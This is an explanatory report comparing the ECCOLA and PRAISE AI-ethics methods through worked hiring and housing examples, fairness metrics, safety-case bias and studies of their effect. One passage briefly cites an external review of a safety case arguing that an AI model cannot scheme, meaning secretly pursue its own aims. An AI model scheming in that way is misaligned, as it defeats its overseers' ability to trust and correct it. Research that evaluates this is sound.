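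Judging by their titles, the two fairness cards cover who can use a system and who has a say in it. The team might ask whether a blind applicant can upload her CV, or whether anyone has spoken to people who apply for these jobs. They could answer both questions well without comparing the results for men and women. Agbese and colleagues searched the deck in 2021 for guidance on managing data and found none on either fairness card.

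Card 8, on data quality, addresses the problem more directly. Two of its questions are "What are good or poor quality data in your system?" and "How is the quality and integrity of data evaluated?" If the software learned from the company's past hiring decisions, these questions may lead someone to ask whether those decisions were good. The team would record this in a note on a data card and perhaps in a backlog item, so anyone who later reviews the team's work on fairness would need to look beyond the fairness cards.

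A team using PRAISE deals with discrimination twice. Porter and colleagues list non-discrimination under non-maleficence (avoiding unjustified harm), alongside safety and privacy, and again under justice, alongside fairness and equity. The CV team would first record the gap as a harm, because capable women lose interviews when the software undervalues them. They would have to support their claims about how likely and how severe this harm is, and try to reduce it. Under justice, they would then consider the remaining risk and ask who gains from the software and at whose expense.

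The two steps catch different problems. Software could reject men and women at the same rate and still be unjust, for example if it saved the company a week's work but gave applicants nothing in return for the risk of a wrong rejection. Dealing with harm first also stops the company from using its savings to excuse a bias against women that it hasn't tried to remove.

If different people write the arguments about harm and justice, each may leave the gap for the other to address. A simple remedy is to put the same test result under both claims. The finished case would then contain evidence that an ECCOLA note might lack. But PRAISE sets no threshold for when a gap counts as a harm, and gives no rule for choosing between conflicting measures of fairness.

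### Accountability

ECCOLA's accountability cards cover auditability (18), the ability to redress (19) and minimising negative impacts (20). For the CV software, the team might ask whether an outsider could reconstruct why it rejected a particular applicant, and whether that applicant could get the decision changed. In response, the team might log every score and write a user story about appeals.

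Some of the material most relevant to accountability is on other cards. In 2023, Agbese and colleagues compared the deck with an accountability principle from professional record-keeping, which requires documentation, audits and clear lines of responsibility. Cards 18 and 20 fully met the principle, as did card 4, on documenting trade-offs, and card 9, on access to data. The redress card met it only partly.

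Teams may also skip the theme, as many students did in ECCOLA's early trials. Vakkuri and colleagues report that 53% of the teams used the cards describing AI ethics principles, compared with an average of 75% for the other cards. A team building a CV-screening tool that skipped the theme might launch without a log, and nobody could then explain the first months of rejections.

PRAISE has a larger gap here. Porter and colleagues list responsibility among the values that most sets of AI principles share, and they describe moral accountability and legal liability for accidents as one of the new problems that autonomous systems raise. Yet responsibility is not one of PRAISE's principles, and neither responsibility nor accountability appears in the table of what the four core principles cover. A team could therefore fill in every matrix without naming anyone accountable for mistakes.

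Teams using PRAISE might still reach the question of blame indirectly. Transparency in PRAISE covers human decisions, so an investigator could find out who chose the training data. The group that assessed Dora, the hospital telephone assistant, came to consider blame by discussing clinicians' lack of control. But three of PRAISE's creators were in that group, and a less experienced team might have recorded the lack of control without considering who was to blame.

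Porter and colleagues want affected people to help build each case, and accept that this may mean adapting the pattern. It would be safer for the CV team to add a claim that a named manager can overturn any rejection and has the time to do so. The evidence could be her job description and a log of the rejections she has reviewed. If the log is still empty after a year, the company should find out whether applicants know about her.

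### Privacy

ECCOLA is most concrete on privacy. Card 7, on privacy and data, has questions about encryption, anonymisation and access to protected information. Card 9 covers who can access users' data and in what circumstances. A developer can investigate these questions the same afternoon. They might find that all 40 recruiters in the company can open every CV although only two are filling the job, and they could add the fix to the backlog like any other task.

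PRAISE puts privacy under avoiding harm and consent under respect for autonomy. The team therefore has to consider both what would happen if somebody stole the CVs and whether the applicants agreed to have them stored. An applicant who must tick a box before she can apply has little choice, even if the security is excellent. A team answering ECCOLA's questions about encryption could easily miss this.

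The severity of a privacy harm is hard to record in the matrix because there is no settled scale for it. Severity also varies within a group. A leaked CV would mean some embarrassment and more junk mail for most applicants, but it could reveal the new address of a woman who has moved to escape a violent partner. If the team writes "minor" beside "applicants", the entry will badly understate the harm to her.

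Encryption and access rules also do not determine how long the company should keep the CVs. ECCOLA's makers found that their deck gave little guidance on this.

### The search for gaps in ECCOLA

For the 2021 study, Agbese and colleagues asked how well ECCOLA supports governance, by which they meant the rules and supervision that let an organisation control and audit what it does. They started from a framework by Singapore's data protection regulator and reduced it to three areas:

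- **Corporate governance:** who supervises decisions and answers for them.
- **Data governance:** how the organisation manages raw data, such as the old CVs that train the software.
- **Information governance:** how it manages its records, such as the score that the software gives an applicant and the email rejecting her.

The researchers found no agreed principles for governing data and information in AI development, so they borrowed general ones from data and records managers. They compiled their own list for corporate governance, then read each card and marked whether it contained practices from each area.

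All 21 cards covered corporate governance. Agbese and colleagues concluded that the main gap was in information governance, but their table shows that 11 cards covered it, only one fewer than covered data governance. The cards that lacked it are more revealing, because they included those on privacy, data quality and redress, where good records matter a great deal. An applicant cannot challenge her score if the company has lost it, and deleting her CV does not fully protect her if the score and the email remain on file.

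### The GARP extension and card 21

The same ten researchers followed this up in the 2023 paper, using the Generally Accepted Recordkeeping Principles (GARP), eight principles from ARMA International, an association of records managers. Agbese and colleagues turned each principle into a list of practices and compared every card with each list. A card met a principle fully if it contained all the practices, and partly if it contained at least one.

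| GARP principle | What it requires of an organisation | Cards meeting it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | A senior person oversees its records | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| **Transparency** | People with an interest can check how it works | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| **Integrity** | Records are authentic and reliable | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| **Protection** | Private and confidential records are secure | 8 | 13 | 0 |
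| **Compliance** | It follows the law and its own policies | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| **Availability** | Staff can find accurate records quickly | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| **Retention** | It keeps records for an appropriate time | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| **Disposition** | It disposes of unneeded records securely | 0 | 9 | 12 |

Retention and disposition come out worst, but the zeros in the third column mean little. To meet the retention principle in full, a card would have to cover eight practices, including how long to keep records for financial and for historical purposes, and hardly any card for software developers would do that. Some cards also don't need to mention retention. The 12 that omit it include the card on environmental impact, where few readers would expect it. The stronger finding is that no card deals with the subject directly, and even the privacy card covers it only in part.

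The coding also involved considerable judgement. All 21 cards met the integrity principle because Agbese and colleagues accepted allusions to the relevant practices as well as explicit statements. In 2021, they found no information governance on the redress card, but in 2023 they judged that it fully met three of the eight principles: integrity, transparency and compliance. The two studies used different scales, but both used GARP to define good information governance.

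To fill the gap, Agbese and colleagues proposed a ninth theme, governance, with one new card. It is card 21, although it would be the twenty-second in the deck because the numbering starts at 0. Its motivation is that people will trust a system more if they know it will not store their records indefinitely. Hackers could steal old records, and the authorities could demand them for purposes that the people concerned never expected. The card has five questions, which ask in substance:

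1. Does the organisation maintain records in line with its policies?
2. Has it told users how long it keeps their records?
3. Has it told them why it may need to keep some for longer?
4. Does it destroy obsolete records as regulations require?
5. Does it dispose of records securely, and no later than the end of the retention period?

The card's five questions would help a company that had never thought about deletion. But companies with two-year and ten-year retention policies could both satisfy all five, because none of the questions concerns how long data should be kept. The card's practical example, which is about recruitment, gives a different reason for managing records well, namely that recommendations become ineffective if the system does not regularly update people's information to reflect their skills. A company could follow that reasoning and still keep rejected applicants' records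 for years, asking them to send updates.

Nobody had tried the card with a development team when the paper appeared. Agbese and colleagues followed the first three steps of a six-step method for designing such tools, in which they identified the problem, set out what a solution should achieve and designed the card. They left demonstration and evaluation for later studies, and acknowledged this as possibly one of the biggest threats to the validity of their work. They also acknowledged that the coding was open to their own interpretation. Four of the ten researchers had written the main article on ECCOLA, so they knew the deck well but were also judging their own tool. The two papers show that ECCOLA contains little about retention, but they provide no evidence that card 21 changes how long anyone keeps records.

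### The CV software in both tools

The product owner, a developer and a recruiter start with ECCOLA and choose the cards on data quality, redress and retention.

On data quality, the developer thinks of CVs with missing dates. The recruiter worries that the software learned from ten years of the company's hiring, because she remembers managers who turned down anyone with a career break. The developer checks and finds that the software deducts points for any gap in employment longer than six months. Thirty of the 100 women have such a gap, compared with 20 of the 200 men. The product owner writes on the card, "Breaks count against women and are irrelevant to running a depot," and adds a backlog item to remove breaks from the score. In a second test, the software shortlists 61 men (30.5%) and 23 women (23%), a ratio of 0.75.

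The redress card leads to a user story: "As a rejected applicant, I can ask a recruiter to read my CV again, so that I don't miss an interview because of a mistake by the software." The retention card takes five minutes because the company already has a two-year retention policy and a secure way to delete files. The only change is a sentence in the rejection email that tells applicants about the retention period.

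Before the launch, the company's board asks for an ethics case. The team uses PRAISE and invites four people who have applied for similar jobs, two of whom have had career breaks. Together they fill in the matrix:

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Restrictions on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Saves 40 hours of reading per vacancy: certain, large | Misses good managers: likely, moderate | None |
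| Recruiters | Less routine reading: certain, moderate | Blame for a shortlist they did not choose: possible, severity disputed | May interview only the people on the shortlist |
| Men who apply | An answer in two days instead of three weeks: very likely, small | Wrong rejection: likely, severe. Leak of CV: unlikely, severity varies | Must accept the software in order to apply |
| Women who apply | Same as for men | Same as for men, but wrong rejection may be more likely (ratio 0.75) | Same as for men |

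Applicants get a small benefit and bear a severe risk that they cannot avoid. Under PRAISE's rules on combinations of roles, the team must compensate them or change the arrangement. The team decides to let any applicant ask for a recruiter to read their CV from the start. If one applicant in ten asks, reading those CVs will take four of the 40 hours the recruiters saved. The team also lets recruiters add names to the shortlist, since they may take the blame for it.

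One of the applicants then asks what she would get in return for two years of storage. The recruiter says that she might hear about another job. The company checks its files and finds that it has interviewed nine people from stored CVs in the past two years, all within five months of their rejection. PRAISE has a rule that nobody should bear only risk. The team applies this rule to the storage by itself and cuts the period to six months. The ECCOLA session could have reached the same decision, but nobody in it had a reason to question the policy.

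Deleting CVs sooner makes it harder to check for bias later. The company keeps totals of how many men and women applied and how many of each got through, because it will want those figures next year. The totals will show any gap between men and women but not its cause. The developer found the problem with career breaks only because he still had the CVs.

The ratio is still 0.75. With so few applications, chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly one time in five, so the team cannot tell whether any bias remains. The product owner suggests a minimum of 0.8 because she has heard of a rule of thumb, adopted by US agencies in 1978, that treats a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. The software would have needed to shortlist two more women to meet that minimum. Equal rates would have required about eight more, and a minimum of 0.7 would have required none.

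The team could write any of these figures on an ECCOLA card as an acceptance criterion, or attach the test result to a PRAISE goal such as "Women have a fair chance of an interview". The PRAISE diagram would look equally complete whichever minimum they chose. Only the PRAISE meeting, though, includes people with a reason to object. One of the women asks why she should accept anything below 1, and the product owner can only reply that other companies use 0.8.

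They agree to test the software on 3,000 past applications before launch. If a gap remains, a recruiter will read every CV that scores just below the mark. The group still has to decide what counts as "just below".

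## Why critics say the verdict is left to human interpretation

ECCOLA and PRAISE are both meant to leave the verdict to people. Vakkuri and colleagues designed ECCOLA to raise questions for its users to answer. Porter and colleagues want PRAISE to support people's deliberation, and they warn at the start and end of their article against turning it into an algorithm or a tick-box exercise. Critics reply that an organisation can then reach whatever verdict suits it.

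The criticism combines four complaints:

- Users choose which issues count.
- They have no threshold for calling an issue resolved.
- They weigh conflicting values without a fixed rule.
- The people who build the system assess their own work.

Addressing one complaint may not address the others. For example, a strict limit on the number of misranked gas leaks doesn't help a tenant whose problem the team never listed.

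### Choosing which issues count

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that companies can define words like "justice" to fit product features and business goals they have already chosen. He gives the example of sustainability, which hardly anyone opposes and which even the oil and gas industry invokes to promote its use of AI. The council could do the same with fairness by defining a fair ranking as one that ignores which estate a request comes from. It would then have no reason to ask whether years of neglect had left one estate with more dangerous wiring.

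Porter and colleagues reply to Munn that PRAISE explains its contested terms, gives teams a place to argue about trade-offs, and leaves room for the detailed work on datasets that he prefers. This reply is fair but incomplete. PRAISE's definition of "equitable" takes account of existing injustices, so the council could not use its narrow definition of fairness. But the team still decides which people to list as affected and what counts as an "undue" restriction on those people's autonomy.

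ECCOLA offers less protection because users can discard any card if they record why, and that record restrains a team only if someone outside the team reads it.

Munn would rather see money spent on wider questions of oppression or on narrower ones such as accuracy and auditing. But the narrower work requires similar choices. An auditor measuring the accuracy of the council's ranking must decide whether a gas leak ranked too low matters more than a dripping tap ranked too high.

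### Deciding when an issue is resolved

In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 392 papers on evaluating whether AI is trustworthy and based their main findings on 34 of them. The most common methods were conceptual, meaning that their designers had not tested them or had not explained how to carry them out. Even in similar industries, researchers using similar methods applied different criteria. McCormack and Bendechache want benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each kind of use, which PRAISE does not have.

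Safety engineers often judge safety without a number too. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump that its makers want to call "adequately safe for routine use". Adequately safe means they have reduced every hazard to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. But that standard comes from official guidance, whereas a PRAISE team has to agree on its own standard.

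The lack of a number therefore matters less than who sets the standard and when. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one it has met. The council's developers could instead write down, before the test, that the system must not rank more than one gas leak in 500 below the top band. If the test shows one in 300 ranked too low, they can still relax the limit, but they will have to explain the change to anyone who has seen the original.

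### Weighing values that conflict

Munn also complains that principles don't settle what to do when good things conflict. Under one set of principles, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Information technology helps people communicate and do business, but it also adds to the carbon emissions that harm other species. The principle doesn't specify how much of that harm to accept for those benefits.

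A fixed rule would settle such conflicts, but often badly. If safety always outranked privacy, the council could collect every tenant's full medical history to prevent a single illness caused by a broken boiler. If privacy always came first, it could not ask whether there was a newborn baby in a freezing flat. *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, from the innovation foundation Nesta, more generally rejects the idea that people can reduce ethics to principles and deduce the answers from them. They also have to interpret the situation.

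PRAISE's four core principles come from medical ethics, where some critics go further and argue that relying on them makes people less sensitive to what a particular case requires. These critics would rather compare a hard case with clearer ones. Porter and colleagues reply that people can do both, and that applying the principles takes judgement anyway.

The absence of a fixed rule is therefore not much of a fault, but it means that two conscientious groups could study the same PRAISE matrices and disagree about whether to go ahead. Their disagreement would be reasonable if they worked in different towns and one town had many more elderly tenants, but worrying if the only difference was that one meeting included a persuasive speaker. Nobody can tell from a single verdict which of these influenced it.

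### Builders who assess their own work

McCormack and Bendechache describe the evaluation of trustworthy AI as "primarily dependent on self-assessment". Industry mostly uses questionnaires, such as the European Commission's assessment list, which organisations complete about their own systems. Self-assessment invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and overlook the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

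The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

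Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Ministry of Defence had left the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave also warns about Goal Structuring Notation, which PRAISE uses. He says a diagram that starts from the goal of proving a system safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and a large one gives false comfort. PRAISE users also start from the claim they hope to support, so they face the same danger. Ibrahim Habli, one of PRAISE's creators, had warned with a colleague that such diagrams can create "an illusion of truth".

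Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that reviewers can solve the problem. She discussed the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list. In her view, reviewers have the same confirmation bias as the people who write the cases, and no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might submit. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience because, she argues, a company that must follow a set process has no chance to select favourable evidence.

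Another engineer in the thread, Tracy White, replied that people used to such rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps were enough for their project. Leveson's remedy also suits aircraft better than AI ethics, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations and nobody has a comparable record of what happens when councils rank repairs by machine.

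In *Safety Cases*, the York safety engineers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that teams write safety cases only at the end of a project, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins has since proposed that teams reduce this risk by looking for challenges after adding each layer of the argument, before they go further. A challenge can be a reason to think that a claim is false, or a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose the council claims that its ranking treats tenants fairly. A log showing that the system repeatedly put one estate's urgent repairs last would suggest that the claim is false. If council staff had written all the test requests, the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it.

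*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a company writing a safety case for its own advanced AI model may also set out to show that the model is safe instead of finding out whether it is. The paper suggests the same remedy, a systematic search for objections, which engineers call "defeaters".

Published cases rarely show such a search. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that many papers from the past two decades contained part of an assurance case but mentioned no defeaters. The researchers found only six usable safety arguments, even counting their own work on small drones. A search by a case's own authors also has limits, especially if half of them work for the developer, as they did in Dora's case.

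### What measurement can settle

An obvious response to all this is to replace opinions with numbers. Fairness is the best place to try, because researchers have many established measures for it. Suppose the council buys software that flags tenants who are likely to miss next month's rent, so that it can send them a warning letter. There are 1,000 tenants on each of two estates. On Northgate half of them will miss the payment, and on Southgate a fifth will. Four quantities describe how the software performs on each estate:

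- **Base rate (p):** the share of all tenants who will miss the payment.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged tenants who will miss it.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of tenants who will miss it but whom the software fails to flag.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of tenants who will pay but whom the software flags anyway.

Anyone who knows the first three can work out the fourth:

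FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 on both estates, so it seems to treat them equally. On Northgate, 500 tenants will miss the payment and the software flags 400 of them. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 100 of the 500 tenants who will pay, or 20%. On Southgate, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 who will miss the payment and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who will pay, or 5%. A reliable tenant is therefore four times as likely to get an undeserved warning on Northgate.

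The team can remove that gap, but only by opening another:

| Version of the software | Reliable tenants wrongly flagged (Northgate / Southgate) | Missed payments not flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Flags far fewer people on Northgate | 5% / 5% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Uses better data on Northgate | 5% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 94% / 80% |

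As long as the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, no useful version can make all three measures equal. Somebody has to choose which equality matters, and the choice depends on what a flag does to people. If it leads to a warning letter, reliable tenants will care most about wrong flags. If it leads to an offer of help with the rent, the people the software misses have more reason to complain. The officer who visits everyone on the list may care most about how many flags are correct.

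People also have to interpret the base rate. If many Northgate tenants miss the rent because their benefits arrive late, the council might do better to move the due date than to improve the software.

McCormack and Bendechache reach a similar conclusion from the literature. Fairness has automated tests, but a person still has to decide what is fair in each case, and experts and laypeople often disagree about that. Fewer measures exist for other principles. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI. It classifies established metrics for fairness but offers mostly starting points for evaluating the other six.

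The numbers are still useful because they turn a vague dispute about whether the software is fair into a specific one. The council can ask whether it should send 75 fewer undeserved warnings on Northgate if that means missing 300 more people who won't pay, and a tenants' association can argue about that without knowing any statistics.

### Language models as authors and critics

Assurance cases can run to hundreds of pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that human reviewers may end up checking mostly the presentation. Because manual review also takes a lot of time and labour, the paper looks to large language models to automate it. It adds that people who write assurance cases may assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. If the council's developers left out something they took for granted, a model would have the same trouble as a human reviewer.

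Models can also write the objections. In a 2024 study, two safety experts rated the quality of objections written by a model and agreed very little. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) attributes such disagreement to differences in interpretation and specialist knowledge. It proposes having software rate the objections instead, and tries this on assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Software can apply the same standard every time, but if the experts never agreed on what makes a good objection, a person still has to choose whose standard it applies.

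Current models would probably write better objections than the 2024 models did. But a better model cannot settle what the experts disagree about, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. These experiments also concerned safety rather than ethics. Ethical objections often depend on local facts, such as a failure to consult tenants who work nights, and a model can only raise them if somebody has supplied those facts.

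Having a model write the whole case is riskier. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if a model did the writing. A model is more useful as a critic. The team can list its own objections first and then ask the model for more, so that the model's list doesn't limit what people think of. The team should still answer the objections itself.

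### Practical checks on judgement

None of this removes the need for judgement, but four checks can make a bad judgement easier to spot.

#### Independent reviewers

Outside reviewers can find faults that an argument's writers missed, despite Leveson's doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasons for linking evidence to claims, and unresolved objections.

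Reviewers have to check whether the claims in a case are true. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to check the process instead of the substance. If the council's case includes the claim that the team consulted tenants, the reviewer should ring a few of them and ask what they told the team.

Good review is also expensive. Leveson wrote in 2014 that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as offshore rigs, while the United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Few organisations could pay for the British level of scrutiny for every AI system, so it makes sense to concentrate on the systems that could do the most harm.

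#### Affected people with a real say

After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave recommended that front-line crews and maintenance staff have a major role in writing safety cases, which he wanted to rename "risk cases". He also cited an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, at which senior executives said they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

To give tenants a real say in an ethics case, and not just a chance to comment, the council could let the tenants' association add claims to the argument and require the team to answer the association's objections before anyone approves the system. The association should see the case while the design can still change, because a team that has already finished its system has a strong incentive to explain away objections.

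#### Written dissent

Engineers disagree about whether an objection should stay in the argument once they have answered it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), a study of people who work on such cases, reports that the answer is unclear. In an ethics case the objection should stay, along with the answer and a note of whether the objector accepted it. An entry might read, "The tenants' representative says the phone number is useless to deaf tenants. The team has added a text service. She accepts this for routine repairs but not for gas leaks." Without the last sentence, a reader would assume the team had solved the problem.

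#### Two groups working separately

In the DeepMind review, two people each examined a different branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. A stricter check is to have two groups judge the same claims without talking to each other. Suppose each group reads 20 claims from the council's case and accepts 16, and the groups agree on 16 of the 20 verdicts. Their agreement is 80%, but two groups that each accepted 16 claims at random would agree about 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the statistic used to compare the two safety experts, corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance (12 percentage points) by the maximum possible (32 points), which gives 0.375 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

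With only 20 claims, that figure is rough, and the four disputed claims are more useful. The groups should meet and explain their verdicts on each one. If one group knew something the other did not, the team can add the missing fact to the case. If they have the same facts and still disagree, the team should record both views for whoever makes the final decision.

The groups need to differ in experience as well as membership. Two groups of the council's developers might both accept the claim that the old repair records are complete, because neither includes anyone who gave up reporting repairs years ago.

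## What studies have found about changes in practice

Studies of ethics tools mostly show that people who use them talk about ethical issues and write down some of what they say. One controlled trial suggests that ECCOLA also affects the requirements that student teams write. There is much less evidence on whether the tools change finished products or make a difference to the people those products affect.

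The table below sorts the possible results from weakest to strongest, using the council's repair system as an example.

| Result | Example | Evidence a researcher would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | A developer realises that tenants who write little English may wait longer | Her answers to the same questions before and after a card session |
| **Recorded discussion** | The team writes the problem on a card | The cards or the minutes |
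| **Changed requirements** | The backlog gains a test in four languages | The backlogs of teams with and without the cards |
| **Changed product** | The ranking stops depending on language | The same tests on the system before and after |
| **Changed effects on people** | These tenants wait no longer than others for equally urgent repairs | Repair records, and a similar council to compare them with |

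A team can achieve any of these without the next one. It may write a requirement and never implement it, or build a feature that makes no difference to anybody. Researchers also need a comparison, because the team might have noticed the problem without the tool.

### Reading a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, changes what developers say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

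The participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to their choices on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result stayed the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the code.

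The code could do little to improve the answers to some of the dilemmas. In one, participants chose between copying work data to a personal hard drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Of the 34 students who had not seen the code, 32 chose to stay late.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. It compared 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who did not. With groups that small, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap on a single dilemma only if the true gap were at least about 27 percentage points. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same option, compared with 50% of the others. McNamara and colleagues could not treat that as an effect, because a gap that size will sometimes appear by chance in 11 comparisons.

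The researchers used hypothetical dilemmas because they had found in pilot interviews that people might not remember the ethical decisions they had made at work, or might not want to discuss them face to face. This meant the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, so a developer who ticked "stay late" in the questionnaire may still copy the data when facing the same choice at work.

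One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and cut the car's pollution only while they were running. In a more encouraging side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. Knowing about the scandal may have deterred those who mentioned it, but students who follow the news might also have been more cautious to begin with. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly uses "sticky stories" to engage people who are not already champions of responsible AI.

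### Using RESOLVEDD because the course required it

Using a method for several weeks might do more than reading a code once. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five student teams who had to use RESOLVEDD, the nine-step procedure from business ethics that the Jyväskylä group tried before making ECCOLA. Each team of four or five undergraduates spent ten weeks designing a futuristic product and building a prototype, with two lectures on the method and regular sessions with the teaching staff. At the end they presented a poster of the ethical issues they had found and how they had dealt with them. The researchers interviewed each team after the course.

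Using the method, each team recorded its discussions, decisions and reasons, as the course required. At least one team also changed its design after considering how somebody might misuse its product. The team decided to register each unit to its owner biometrically, so that nobody else could use it. The product was only a concept, but this change is more specific than a general claim that the students became aware of ethics.

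The teams still disliked the method. One called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something. The same team said they got "much more out of having good conversations about ethical issues", and that they then picked an angle and forced it into RESOLVEDD to meet the requirement. The paperwork showed that the team had discussed ethics, but may not have shown how they reached their decisions. An assurance argument can have the same fault if a team settles a question by talking and then fills in the template.

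Some students passed accountability on to the product's users, and others argued that nobody needed to be accountable for a prototype. Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that the method did not produce accountability.

The researchers' best-known finding is that commitment to the method ends once people are no longer under pressure to use it. None of the teams had developed their own reason to continue. This fits what the students said in interviews, but those were held soon after the course, and the researchers did not check whether the students used the method in later projects when they had a choice.

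Vakkuri and Kemell also report that the method made the students more responsible. The study had no comparison group or measurement from before the course, so it is hard to know what "more" is relative to. Students who spend ten weeks designing a product together might start to worry about its misuse even without the method. The researchers leave open whether another ethics method would have worked as well.

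### What ECCOLA's first users recorded

Vakkuri and colleagues collected the cards of 27 student teams who had tried early versions of ECCOLA. They graded the notes on each card, giving zero for no notes, one for single words and two for sentences. On average, 53% of the teams (about 14) used the cards on AI ethics principles, and 75% (about 20) used the others.

These figures are a rough measure of the discussion that teams recorded. A team could get a zero after arguing about accountability for an hour if it wrote nothing down, or the top grade for a single sentence written to satisfy its mentor. The researchers also rewrote the deck twice during the course and had no comparison group. The gap between 53% and 75% can help decide which cards need work, but it cannot show what the deck added to the projects.

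ECCOLA's next trial was in real work, but with only two blockchain developers. They averaged six cards per iteration and had a researcher available to help. The number of cards they used does not show whether their software changed.

When the main article on ECCOLA appeared in 2021, three companies were using the deck: a maritime logistics firm with fewer than 30 employees, a data firm with fewer than ten, and a multinational consultancy. Eleven people were involved across the three. In meetings, the companies said the deck worked well alongside their existing methods. The researchers had not yet collected any cards or held formal interviews, so the evidence was limited to encouraging feedback about usability.

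Vakkuri and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the ECCOLA deck increases ethical consideration, meaning that teams discuss or record more ethical issues. They first say they cannot argue from their data that ECCOLA increased it compared with using no ethics tool, because they had no control groups. In the next paragraph, they write that ECCOLA "can thus already be argued to increase ethical consideration during development".

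They give two reasons for the stronger claim. One is that RESOLVEDD seemed to increase ethical consideration, but that study had no control group either. The other is that companies generally ignore ethics, so any discussion must be an improvement. This is plausible for an average company, but some of the companies that worked with the group had volunteered. A firm that volunteers to test an ethics method probably discussed ethics more than most before it received the cards.

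The cautious statement is therefore the one to rely on. Vakkuri and colleagues also say they do not claim that ECCOLA produces ethical AI systems, partly because they know of no benchmark for an ethical system.

The claims in the group's later papers vary in strength. Antikainen and colleagues said that earlier work had initially validated ECCOLA's positive effect on developers' attention to ethics, even when nobody enforced its use, but they gave no figures. That autumn, Agbese and colleagues called the method novel and said that nobody had analysed it beyond its development and validation.

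### The controlled trial of ECCOLA

The Jyväskylä group ran one trial with a control group. Master's students in teams of three to five spent six weeks on a software project for a real company. The researchers put students with similar confidence in their programming on the same team, ordered the teams from least to most confident, and gave ECCOLA to the odd-numbered ones. Some students dropped out and the researchers merged a few teams, which left nine teams with ECCOLA and six without.

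The researchers chose four cards for the ECCOLA teams, on stakeholder analysis, system reliability, privacy and data, and system security. They also gave the control teams three cards, so that those teams would not feel neglected. The researchers called these "placebos", although the cards contained real advice on writing user stories. One covered stakeholder analysis, and the other two explained functional and non-functional requirements.

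The teams wrote 298 user stories in total. The researchers labelled each one by subject and by whether it was mainly about people or mainly about technology. They also scored the stories with INVEST, a six-point checklist for well-written stories.

| | ECCOLA teams | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams** | 9 | 6 |
| **User stories** | 179 | 119 |
| **Mainly about people** | 61% | 31% |
| **About usability** | 29% | 9% |
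| **About users' control** | 8% | 2% |
| **About security** | 15% | 15% |
| **Average INVEST score** | 60.7% | 53.2% |
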